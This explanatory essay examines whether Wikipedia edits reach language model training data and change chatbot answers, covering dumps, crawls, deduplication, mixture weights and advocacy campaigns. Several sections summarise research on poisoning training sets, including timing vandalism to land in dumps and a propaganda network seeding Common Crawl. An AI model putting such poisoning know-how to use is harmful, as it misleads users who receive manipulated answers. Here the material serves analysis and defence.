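# Whether Wikipedia edits can change what language models say, and how to test it

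## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from enormous collections of text. Most of the collections whose makers have described them include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Suppose a volunteer adds a paragraph to the article on a supermarket chain, saying that the chain promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027 and that an animal welfare organisation has since criticised it for slow progress. The volunteer cites a newspaper for both statements. Some time later, a shopper who has never seen the article asks a chatbot about the chain. The question is whether the edit changes the chatbot's answer, and whether it would do so even if the shopper asked only how many stores the chain has.

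Both parts of the question are harder than they look because they compare what happened with something that did not happen. A chatbot that mentions the egg promise may have got it from another text. The newspaper story is on the web, and the chain's press release and the campaigners' complaint probably are too. In *Small edits, large models*, a study of a real editing campaign on animal welfare, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) note that the information the campaign adds to Wikipedia also circulates in news coverage, trade publications and corporate press releases. They count this in the campaign's favour because the other texts reinforce the edit, but it also makes the effect of the edit alone harder to determine.

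### What training does with a paragraph

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words ("cage-free" might become "cage", "-" and "free"), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a chosen body of text, the corpus, through the model, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. When the model processes the words "promised to sell only cage-free" in the volunteer's paragraph, the adjustment makes "eggs" a little more likely in that context. The paragraph leaves only a tiny shift in parameters that every other text in the corpus also shifts, so the model has no separate record of it that someone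 could later look up or delete.

Loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one: if "eggs" had a probability of 80 per cent, the loss is 0.22, and if it had 10 per cent, the loss is 2.30. For a passage of N tokens one takes the average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

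perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the passage about as well as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely options. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

In one experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, further training on text from the campaign's edits lowered a small model's perplexity on animal welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. This means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the right tokens rose from about 8 per cent to about 12 per cent. That is a real improvement in prediction, but it may not change any answers. Suppose that after the words "the chain's eggs are mostly" a model gives "free-range" a probability of 40 per cent and "cage-free" 8 per cent, and training raises "cage-free" to 12 per cent. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token will still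 write "free-range". One that samples tokens according to their probabilities will write "cage-free" in 12 answers out of a hundred instead of 8, and a person who asks once will not notice the difference. Brazilek and colleagues list this gap between how well a model predicts text and what a chatbot says in conversation among the study's limitations.

The further training in that experiment was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a small set of texts, such as a few hundred passages about supermarkets. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for pretraining because it takes much less compute. However, fine-tuning gives the passages under study more influence than they would have in pretraining, because they make up a large part of the fine-tuning data and almost none of the pretraining data.

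Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Before post-training, a model may respond to "What is this supermarket's animal welfare policy?" with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Developers therefore train it on examples of questions with good answers, and on ratings that people or other models give to competing answers. Even if the pretraining corpus makes a disparaging remark about the supermarket more probable, post-training might teach the assistant not to make such remarks.

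### Training and live search

The volunteer's paragraph can also reach the shopper without any training. Many chatbots use live search, which looks up web pages while the chatbot is answering and gives the model their text along with the question. If the Wikipedia article is among those pages, the paragraph can appear in an answer on the day the volunteer writes it. Once another editor removes it, it disappears from answers about as quickly, though a search engine may keep a copy for a while.

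Training is slow by comparison. The paragraph has to be on the page when someone copies the page for a corpus, the developer has to use that copy, and months may pass before the model reaches the public. Each model has a training cutoff, a date after which little or none of its training text was written. But whatever the model learned from the paragraph stays for as long as people use that model, even if an editor deleted the paragraph a week after the page was copied.

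Advice on how to influence chatbots often fails to distinguish between training data and live search. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), political consultant Tim Chambers tells candidates that they need to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages from which developers take training text, so a page that enters it now can affect future models, which may arrive after the election. Jordan Haines gives advice that is more useful to a candidate. He is chief technology officer of Run for Something, a progressive group that supports people standing for office, and his team built a tool that tracks what chatbots say about them. In WTOP News' *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), he explains that chatbots often search the web in real time, so a race has to show up in ordinary search results first.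 Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose race chatbots did not seem to recognise. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, to get the race listed there. If that helped in the same election year, it presumably did so through search.

An advocacy group with no election date has reason to care about both live search and training. But the difference matters a lot when interpreting evidence. If a chatbot states the egg promise and links to the Wikipedia article, that shows live search works, but not whether training does.

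### Three claims in one

The statement "Editing Wikipedia changes what models say about the subject of the edit, and only that" contains three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Researchers can check whether the edited text entered the training corpus by looking at records of dates, copies and filters, and by searching the corpus if its makers have published it. Even if the text is there, it may not affect what the model says, since a model may be trained on a paragraph and retain almost nothing of it.

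Testing whether the edits change a model's answers on the edited subject requires target queries, which are questions about what the edits address, such as "What is Aldi's animal welfare policy?" It also requires a fair comparison between a model that had the paragraph in its training text and one that did not. Asking once before and once after is not enough, because answers vary so much that a single change could be chance. Haines told WTOP News that his team found a lot of "volatility and noise" in chatbots' answers about some 400 candidates, and that asking the same question in another language brought different sources and different answers.

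Another claim is that the edits leave other answers about the same entities unchanged. Off-target queries test this by asking about the same supermarket or politician on a different matter, such as "How many stores does Aldi have?" Any change in those answers that the edits caused is called spillover. This claim is harder to support than the others because it is a claim of no effect. Someone who asks two models ten store-count questions and sees no difference may have asked too few questions, or questions too blunt to detect a small effect. Supporting the claim requires an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would still count as negligible and then show that the true difference is smaller.

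The choice of off-target queries also matters. A paragraph about hens is unlikely to change a chatbot's answer about how many stores a company has. But Brazilek and colleagues also include a restaurant's bare name, with no question attached, among their off-target queries. If a chatbot responds to the name with a short description of the company that mentions caged hens, that could be counted as spillover or as the campaign's intended effect. They argue that a model which learns from an article with a section on animal welfare controversies will associate the brand with them. Anyone who wants that association wants some answers to change even when the query isn't about animal welfare.

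### What "change" can mean

The question is hard partly because an answer can change in several ways. The chatbot may state a new fact, for instance that the chain promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. It may bring up the subject when the shopper asked only for a description of the chain. Or it may describe the chain more or less favourably without changing the facts.

Knowledge of facts, unprompted mentions and stance need different measurements. A reader can check facts against a list of correct answers and count unprompted mentions, but measuring stance requires someone to judge tone, which is less reliable. Learning new facts can also change a chatbot's stance in either direction. A chatbot that learns of the egg promise may describe the supermarket more warmly, and one that learns of the slow progress may describe it less warmly, though both facts came from the same paragraph.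 The subtitle of the 2026 study refers to shaping "LLM values". If those values can be measured, they are a general stance on the treatment of animals, which is much broader than knowledge of a supermarket's eggs.

Some edits add few or no facts but change how much space an article gives to each theme. In *Knowledge Poisoning at Scale*, Zlochin compares the Wikipedia article on Zionism from before October 2023 with later versions and finds that about a fifth of the old text survived. He used keyword lists to track the space given to four themes, all already present in the old version. Text on Zionism as a colonial project roughly tripled, and text on Jewish return to a historic homeland fell to near the bottom. He regards the rewriting as a coordinated ideological takeover and says that models absorb the "relative weight" of themes in an article as well as its contents. If he is right about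 the models, most of the effect would be in what a chatbot mentions first and how it frames it, which a test of factual recall would miss. But he tested no models, so his claim about them is a hypothesis.

### Who edits, and within which rules

A prankster who replaces the supermarket's store count with a joke commits vandalism. A public relations agency that deletes the criticism without disclosing that the supermarket pays it is doing covert promotion. The volunteer with the newspaper citation does neither, as long as the source is reliable, the wording is neutral, and other editors have had a chance to object. Pretraining processes whatever text the copy contains, regardless of the editor's motive. The kinds of edit differ in how long they tend to stay on the page and in how we should judge a model that picks them up. If a sourced edit fills a gap, a model that learns from it may simply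 be better informed.

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), whose work the 2026 study examined, describe themselves as volunteers who follow Wikipedia's rules. They are a loose coalition of editors who add sourced material about the treatment of animals to articles on companies, politicians and public bodies. Their tracked work consists of 125 edits on 115 pages. Gnauck, one of the study's three authors, belongs to PAW, and the authors disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations.

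Such a campaign may be unwelcome even if it follows the rules. Brazilek and colleagues describe PAW's edits as factual but deliberately focused on animal welfare, so an advocate is choosing what to add even where every sentence is true. Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about this in the comments on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study. One objected that Wikipedia exists to describe its subjects neutrally and is not a propaganda tool. Another quoted the rule against recruiting people to edit "in order to influence decisions on Wikipedia". A third replied that this rule forbids bringing in allies to win a dispute among editors, not inviting newcomers to improve articles on a theme. Defenders of PAW added that an article that leaves out documented abuse on farms is not neutral either. The third commenter's reading seems right for the passage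 as quoted, though the rule would still apply to a campaign that began to organise votes on disputed articles.

### The same belief on opposite sides

People in political disputes have made similar claims about Wikipedia and AI for some years. Hot Air's *Wikipedia's Anti-Conservative Bias Is Infecting AI Models* (2024) relays a report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think-tank. Rozado found more negative attitudes in entries on conservative figures than in entries on liberal ones, and warned of the consequences for model training. The Daily Wire's *Wikipedia silences its own founder now its leftist bias is training AI* claims that models absorb and amplify Wikipedia's left-leaning bias in a feedback loop. It cites a University of Stuttgart study, but says the researchers blame the process of making models safe and helpful. This process is part of post-training,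 so the study is poor evidence against Wikipedia.

Opposing sides in the dispute over Israel and the Palestinians both assume that Wikipedia edits can influence AI models, but they blame each other for the slanted editing. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, says that biased pages on Hamas and Zionism are still being used in AI training, according to Stub (2026), in *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site*. The Israeli business newspaper Globes also warns that models may reproduce slanted edits because they learn from Wikipedia. Tech for Palestine's *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026) rejects the ADL's earlier findings as fabricated or flawed, and accuses pro-Israel groups of seeking influence over Wikipedia to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The two sides' agreement that edits influence models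 is weaker evidence than it may appear, because each has a motive to think the other's editing is powerful. The ADL's analysis relies on Wikipedia's public editing records, which show changes to articles but cannot show whether those changes affected a model.

Commentators who do look at chatbots tend to compare them informally. Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* recounts conversations about whether an outbreak had a natural origin. ChatGPT's first answer leaned towards a natural origin and Gemini softened its position when challenged, while Grok, which did not use Wikipedia for the task, gave a more neutral answer from the start. The three models come from different companies and differ in their training text, post-training and search tools, so Wikipedia is only one of many possible causes of the difference in their answers.

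## How an edit gets from a Wikipedia page into a training corpus

A model can learn from the volunteer's paragraph about cage-free eggs only if someone copies the supermarket's article while the paragraph is on it. Software then turns the page into plain text, and filters keep or discard the result. The paragraph can be lost at any of these steps. Even if it gets through, the corpus may also contain several older versions of the article that have nothing about eggs.

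### Surviving review

Other editors can delete, shorten or reword a new paragraph before anyone copies the page. Suppose one of them keeps the sentence about the supermarket's promise but cuts the one about slow progress because they think it gives too much space to criticism. A model trained on the shortened version would learn about the promise but not the slow progress.

In the security paper *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how quickly editors undo changes to English Wikipedia, using edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions (edits that undo an earlier edit) by phrases editors often leave in the comment field, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About half of the reversions came within five minutes of the edit and 90 per cent within a day, but roughly 32 per cent took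 more than an hour. This method underestimates the delay, because some reversions undid an earlier edit. The figures also cover only reverted edits, so they don't show how many edits, good or bad, are never undone.

A neutral paragraph with a newspaper citation is much more likely than a prank to reach a training corpus. If it stays up for a year, any copy of the page made during that year will include it, so the volunteer doesn't need to know when copies are made. For a campaign like PAW's, how quickly editors revert edits therefore matters less than whether they accept the text at all.

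### Dumps and paid feeds

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2023, so makers of training sets have mostly used dumps. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, used to make a dump of the English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. It decided on 12 January 2026 to make only one a month, and the run due on 20 January never started. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker, records the decision.

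The Wikimedia Foundation is also changing the format of its downloads. Its *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs people to new files called MediaWiki Content File Exports, which hold wikitext, the markup that editors type, and details such as the date of each revision. The Foundation has deprecated most of the older files of page text, but one of its engineers wrote in the task tracker that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles", an older file that holds the current text of the articles. Some files also hold every past revision, including paragraphs that editors have since deleted, but a developer who wants one clean copy of each article has little reason to use those files.

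A software fault can leave a paragraph out of a dump even though it is live on Wikipedia. In design notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers wrote that the old dump system "frequently skips rows due to runtime errors". The new system builds its copy from a stream of edit events, and some of those can also be lost. The engineers therefore proposed comparing the copy with Wikipedia's own database every day to find and fetch missing revisions.

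Companies that want fresher text can pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service. It offers the latest version of any article, a downloadable file of each language edition, updated hourly, and a live stream of changes. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time, alongside Google and some smaller firms, but did not list OpenAI or Anthropic (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026).

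With an hourly file, an edit could in principle enter a corpus the same day. But the announcement does not specify which customers train models on the feeds and which use them for live search, where fresh text matters much more. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* advises that a fixed snapshot is usually fine for pretraining.

That dataset is one of the ready-made copies that the service publishes for machine learning. The version posted in May 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, holds 7.6 million English and 2.87 million French articles in about 48 gigabytes. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* offers similar material on Kaggle, a site for data science. Such files save developers work, but someone who trains on the May 2026 version a year later will have none of the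 edits made in between.

### Vandalism caught in a dump

Carlini and colleagues studied how much of Wikipedia a vandal could exploit by getting an edit into a dump before editors removed it. They used public records of past edits and dumps, and made no edits themselves. They conservatively estimated that 6.5 per cent of English articles could have carried a bad edit into a dump. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to exploit than English. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

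These percentages describe the twice-monthly dumps of 2022, and the calculation behind them leaves out some of Wikipedia's protections. Carlini and colleagues expected limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on vandals, to keep any real attack well below these rates. They showed that quick reversion alone doesn't keep vandalism out of training data, but they did not study how the edits would affect a model trained on Wikipedia text.

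They proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over a full day, so that nobody would know when a given article would be copied. Because editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5 per cent of articles. Or Wikimedia could hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections by trusted editors before publishing it. On the English edition, a day's wait would let editors catch about 90 per cent of bad edits, compared with 50 per cent in five minutes.

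Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the Foundation does not appear to have adopted either defence. It did not present the move to monthly dumps as a response to the attack. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* says the new system is meant to guarantee a level of service. The new files do come with checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that lets a downloader confirm the file arrived intact. It does not protect against a bad edit that was already in the file when Wikimedia published it.

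### Crawls and copies on other sites

Developers also take Wikipedia text from the web. Jacobs, in *Wikipedia is now getting paid by Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity*, reports that automated scraping for model training has intensified and that scrapers often pose as ordinary visitors. Copyright is not much of an obstacle, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles with credit, and the Foundation has accepted in a court brief that training on copied pages is fair use, according to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

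Because the licence allows copying, many other sites carry Wikipedia articles, and crawlers collect those copies too. The copies are hard to keep out of a corpus. RefinedWeb, which was made from Common Crawl, excluded every page on wikipedia.org because its makers expected developers to add a clean copy of Wikipedia separately. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) still found Wikipedia text in RefinedWeb, copied from other sites.

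If a site copied the article last week, the volunteer's egg paragraph can reach a corpus through that site even after an editor removes the paragraph from Wikipedia. But a crawler will collect a version without the paragraph from a site that copied the article in 2019 and never updated it.

The clearest recent evidence that planted text can enter a corpus by crawling comes from the Pravda network, not Wikipedia. The network is a collection of pro-Kremlin sites that publishes propaganda on an enormous scale. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports an audit of Common Crawl for the network's material. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab believes the network's operators almost certainly mean to influence language models.

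Common Crawl's monthly crawls hold about two billion items each, so even if a single crawl contained all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up one item in 50,000. Their share would be higher on narrow topics that few other sites cover, which is why DFRLab expects an effect on answers about Russian foreign policy. DFRLab could not test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, and most of the Pravda pages are newer.

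DFRLab could test older material. In January 2023, the Russian state outlet RT published an article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and DFRLab found at least 17 copies of it in Common Crawl's data from that year. When the researchers gave Llama the opening sentence, the model completed the article almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, though Meta could have obtained it from somewhere other than Common Crawl.

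The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily get into a model. That is true, since Meta filters what it takes. But the failed test doesn't prove that Meta's filters removed those pages, because a model can train on a text and still be unable to recite it.

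Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the programs on a page, so it misses any text that appears only after a browser runs them. DFRLab found that many pages from Glassbridge, a network linked to Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text for this reason. Wikipedia articles don't have this problem because their text is part of the page itself.

### What stripping the markup removes

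Wikitext is full of code for links, tables, pictures and footnotes. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, most corpus makers run a dump through their own scripts to flatten it into text. This removes the tables, the categories, the infobox (the panel of key facts beside an article) and the citations that connect statements to their sources.

The volunteer's two sentences are ordinary prose and should survive when the page is flattened to text, but the newspaper citation probably won't. On Wikipedia, the citation protects the paragraph from deletion because it lets other editors check the claim. If the citation is dropped, the model is trained on the claim without its source. If the volunteer had put the egg promise in a table of company commitments instead, the promise might have been lost too.

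Developers who use Wikimedia Enterprise's own dataset get the tables, infoboxes and references as separate fields. They also get automatic scores for each article's latest revision, including an estimate of how likely other editors are to revert it. A developer could use this estimate to leave out probable vandalism. This would partly replace the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, but only for developers who choose to do it. The estimate might also flag a new volunteer's legitimate edit, which a cautious developer would then leave out.

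### Filters and duplicates

Text from a crawl goes through rougher filters than text from a dump. C4, a widely used corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, leaves out computer code, boilerplate and whole documents that contain obscene words. If the supermarket's article quotes an offensive remark by a former chief executive, the filter can remove the entire page, including the paragraph about eggs.

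Developers also remove duplicates so that a model doesn't train on the same text repeatedly. C4 keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurred more than once. Perfect deduplication would remove most copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. The versions of the article from before and after the volunteer's edit are also near duplicates, so software that looks for these should keep only one. Unless the developer sets it to prefer the newer version, it may keep the one without the added paragraph.

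In practice, deduplication methods miss many copies. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the same text in C4 that differed only in spaces and line breaks. They also found exact duplicates in part of RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's LLaMA, even though its makers had removed repeated paragraphs. Other Wikipedia copies differed only in their footnote numbers. An article that many sites have copied over the years can therefore appear in a corpus many times, in versions from different dates.

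### Old versions in a new corpus

A developer may state that a corpus includes the March 2023 Wikipedia dump. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such a corpus reflects Wikipedia as it stood at the dump's date. They measured which version of an article the model predicts best.

A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the article versions that best match what it learned. To estimate it, researchers collected one version per month, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited English articles. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of values in each month, and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff.

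Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia dump in that corpus. RedPajama includes a dump from 2023, but the model trained on it did best on Wikipedia versions from the middle of 2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the corpora for passages that resembled the articles and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023. The 2023 dump supplied each article once, while the crawls added old versions, often several times. A crawl made in 2023 can contain Wikipedia text as old as 2016, because new crawls also collect pages that nobody has updated for years.

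The Pile avoided this problem because it contains relatively little crawled text and because its makers counted the Wikipedia dump three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because removing the two extra copies of the dump gave the old versions in the crawled text more influence. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many times each source is counted in training as well as which sources are included.

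If the RedPajama figure held for the supermarket's article, and the volunteer had added the egg paragraph in January 2023, at least four in five copies of the article would lack it. How much that matters depends on the edit. If the older copies never mention eggs, they don't contradict the new paragraph. But if the volunteer had replaced the sentence "The chain has made no commitment on cage-free eggs", the model would train on the old sentence at least four times as often as on the new one, and might well keep repeating it.

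We can learn only a limited amount from this study about a campaign like PAW's. It used the most edited articles, which are unusual, and only their first 512 tokens. Those cover little more than the introduction, while text on animal welfare usually comes further down. The corpora also date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have become better at removing old versions since then. Outsiders can't check this for the largest commercial models, because their makers don't publish their corpora. The method could help campaigners find out which version of their pages a model has learned, but researchers would have to measure perplexity on the edited sections instead of the introductions. PAW's edits cover 115 pages, and the method gave stable results with as few as 100 articles, though it became less reliable at 50.

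### From frozen corpus to released model

Developers can keep using a corpus for years after collecting its text. C4 holds pages from April 2019, and Meta included it in the training data for LLaMA, which came out in February 2023. If someone corrected an error on Wikipedia in May 2019, the error could still have been in the training data of a model released almost four years later.

LLaMA is a good case for a timeline because Meta described its training data. According to Cheng and colleagues, the data included a Wikipedia dump from August 2022, five Common Crawl crawls from 2017 to 2020, and C4. The volunteer's edit and its deletion in this table are invented, but the other dates are real.

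| Date | Event | Where the egg paragraph is |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Common Crawl makes the crawls that Meta later uses | Nowhere, so the copies in these crawls lack it |
| 10 July 2022 | The volunteer adds the paragraph | On the live page |
| August 2022 | Wikimedia makes the dump that Meta later uses | On the live page and in the dump |
| 5 September 2022 | Another editor deletes the paragraph | In the dump only |
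| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA | In the model's training text, next to older versions without it |

The edit takes about seven months to reach a released model, and by then it has been gone from Wikipedia for more than five months. Cheng and colleagues put LLaMA's effective cutoff for Wikipedia between 2017 and 2020, so the model was better at predicting article versions from before the edit than the version that contained it. If the volunteer had waited until September 2022 to add the paragraph, it would have missed the dump, and LLaMA could not have learned it from Wikipedia.

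Seven months is quick compared with the year and a half between the RT article in DFRLab's audit, which appeared in January 2023, and Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Under the monthly schedule that Wikimedia introduced in 2026, an edit that stays up is included in a dump within about a month. The rest of the delay depends on when the developer takes a copy and how long it then spends on training and testing. Developers seldom publish those dates, so a researcher comparing models from before and after an edit can't be sure which ones could have learned it.

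## How much of a model's training one campaign makes up

Even if the volunteer's paragraph reaches a corpus, it supplies only a tiny part of the text a model trains on. For a whole campaign, the share is:

share = (passages × tokens per passage × exposures) ÷ all training tokens

An exposure is one time the model trains on a passage or a rewording of it. If a developer trains the model on the supermarket's article three times, the egg paragraph gets three exposures. The volunteers decide how many passages to write and how long to make them, while the developer decides the number of exposures and the total amount of training.

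### Mixture weights

Developers rarely choose exposures article by article. They give each source a mixture weight, which is the share of training tokens that comes from it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe these weights as probabilities that add up to one. The weight determines how many times the model goes through the source:

passes = mixture weight × all training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

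Under proportional sampling, each source's weight equals its share of the collected text, so the model trains on every source the same number of times. Developers have often given Wikipedia more weight than that. According to Chen and colleagues, a common rule of thumb is to give extra weight to sources with a reputation for quality, such as encyclopedias. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than half a pass over its Common Crawl text.

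Wikipedia's share of more recent training mixtures varies widely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04 per cent of the main pretraining mixture. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used 6.0 per cent for a set of small research models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined figure for academic and wiki text for Soofi S, a German and English model.

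| Model or corpus | Year | Training tokens | Share from Wikipedia | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2020 | Depends on the model | 1.5% | 3 for each pass over the corpus |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Up to 1.4 trillion | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 2025 | 5.93 trillion | 0.04%, with Wikibooks | 0.68 |
| Small research models | 2026 | 12 to 50 billion | 6.0% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
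| Soofi S, first phase | 2026 | About 20 trillion | Part of the 8.0% for academic and wiki text | Varies by source |

Giving Wikipedia a high weight in the training mixture doesn't guarantee that a model sees each passage many times. The small research models' mixture holds 59.85 billion tokens, including 3.62 billion from Wikipedia, but the smallest model trained on only 12 billion tokens. A given Wikipedia passage therefore had about a one in five chance of appearing in that model's training.

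Wikipedia's share of large models' training data has fallen partly because the encyclopedia is small. Olmo 3's developers collected 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. They would have had to repeat this text about 48 times to give it the 3 per cent share that Wikipedia had in GPT-3, but they avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Seven passes would have brought the share to only 0.44 per cent.

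Olmo 3's developers used less than one full pass of the encyclopedia text, including only 2.51 billion of its 3.69 billion tokens in the final mixture. They repeated mathematical web pages about four and a half times and computer code three times. To choose these weights, they trained many very small models on different mixtures, used the results to estimate how each mixture would affect a range of test tasks, and picked the one with the best predicted average. Wikipedia's share of the mixture is almost the same as its share of the collected text, so Olmo 3 gives it essentially no extra weight.

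Some of the articles edited in a campaign would therefore have been left out entirely. Only 4.24 million of the 6.67 million encyclopedia documents contributed any text, so if the selection was random, a given article had a 36 per cent chance of contributing nothing. The Wikipedia copy also dates from March 2023, so Olmo 3 could have learned later edits only from other sources.

The same campaign would have made up about a hundred times as large a share of GPT-3's training text as of Olmo 3's main pretraining text, because GPT-3 was trained on five times as many passes over Wikipedia and a twentieth as much text overall.

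### Later training stages

Many developers now follow the main pretraining with midtraining, a shorter run on selected text. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Wikipedia and Wikibooks in both the pretraining and the midtraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A passage from either source could therefore be used in both stages.

The listed sources for Olmo 3's midtraining include no ordinary Wikipedia articles, but they do include 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that another language model, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, wrote from Wikipedia passages. That is 3.0 per cent of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, and more than the amount of encyclopedia text in the main pretraining. Counting both, about 0.09 per cent of Olmo 3's training through the end of midtraining comes directly or indirectly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

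The late position may matter more than the total suggests. Ettinger and colleagues cite research indicating that models memorise text most strongly near the end of training. But this helps a passage about eggs only if the model-generated questions are about eggs, rather than, for example, when the supermarket opened its first store.

### What developers leave out

These figures come from unusually open projects. Droste and colleagues complain that most makers of open models disclose little about training beyond the total number of tokens. Even a detailed report can leave Wikipedia's weight unclear, as *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) does by breaking its training mixture down by category but putting encyclopedias in an "Etc." row with news and articles.

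Developers of closed models generally disclose less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details about how the company built its training dataset. To calculate a campaign's share of the training data for a current GPT, Claude or Gemini model, an outsider would need the total number of training tokens, Wikipedia's weight at each stage, the date of the Wikipedia copy and the amount of machine rewording. Without this information, any estimate is based on assumptions.

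### What can raise exposures

Copies of a Wikipedia article on other sites can add exposures, but developers may remove those copies before training. Olmo 3's developers removed exact duplicates from their web text, then near duplicates, keeping the most recently crawled page from each group. They then repeated the pages that scored highest for quality. In one example they give, they discard the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and use the top 5 per cent seven times. Twenty copies of the supermarket's article might therefore be reduced to one, which could then be used seven times or not at all, depending on its score.

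The language of an edit can also make a large difference to its share of training. Developers of multilingual models often give smaller languages more weight than their share of the text. One common method raises each language's share to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Chen and colleagues report that mT5, a multilingual model, used T = 3.33. If a corpus had only two languages, one with 1 per cent of the text and the other with 99 per cent, this value of T would raise the smaller language to about 20 per cent of the training text. The model would then train on an edit in the smaller language about twenty times as often as under proportional sampling.

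A language model can raise exposures much further by turning a source text into many new texts, such as explanations or questions with answers. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its makers generated 100 questions with answers from every chosen passage. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on roughly 156 billion tokens, about two passes over the corpus, so each passage supplied about 200 exposures.

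But SYNTH draws on few Wikipedia passages. It starts from a list of about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, ranked by importance, and uses every section of the top 10,000 but only the introductions of the rest. If the supermarket's article is in the lower group and the egg paragraph is in a section on animal welfare, the paragraph gets no exposures. Moving one sentence about eggs into the introduction could change that, though other editors may reasonably object to giving eggs so much prominence.

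Some developers use rewording on a much larger scale. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports training Meta WikiExpert, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens generated from Wikipedia, about 270 times the encyclopedia text collected for Olmo 3. Soofi S's training included five passes over a collection that contains Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic text, along with mathematics and competition problems. The whole collection supplied 5.9 per cent of the first phase, so the rewrites supplied less than that. For models like these, Wikipedia's mixture weight alone can badly understate its influence.

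News reports of the egg promise also expose the model to the fact, but the edit didn't cause those exposures unless the reporter took the fact from Wikipedia. If a model trains on the promise nine times from Wikipedia and ninety times from independent news reports, it would still have trained on it ninety times without the volunteer's edit.

### The case that the effect survives in larger models

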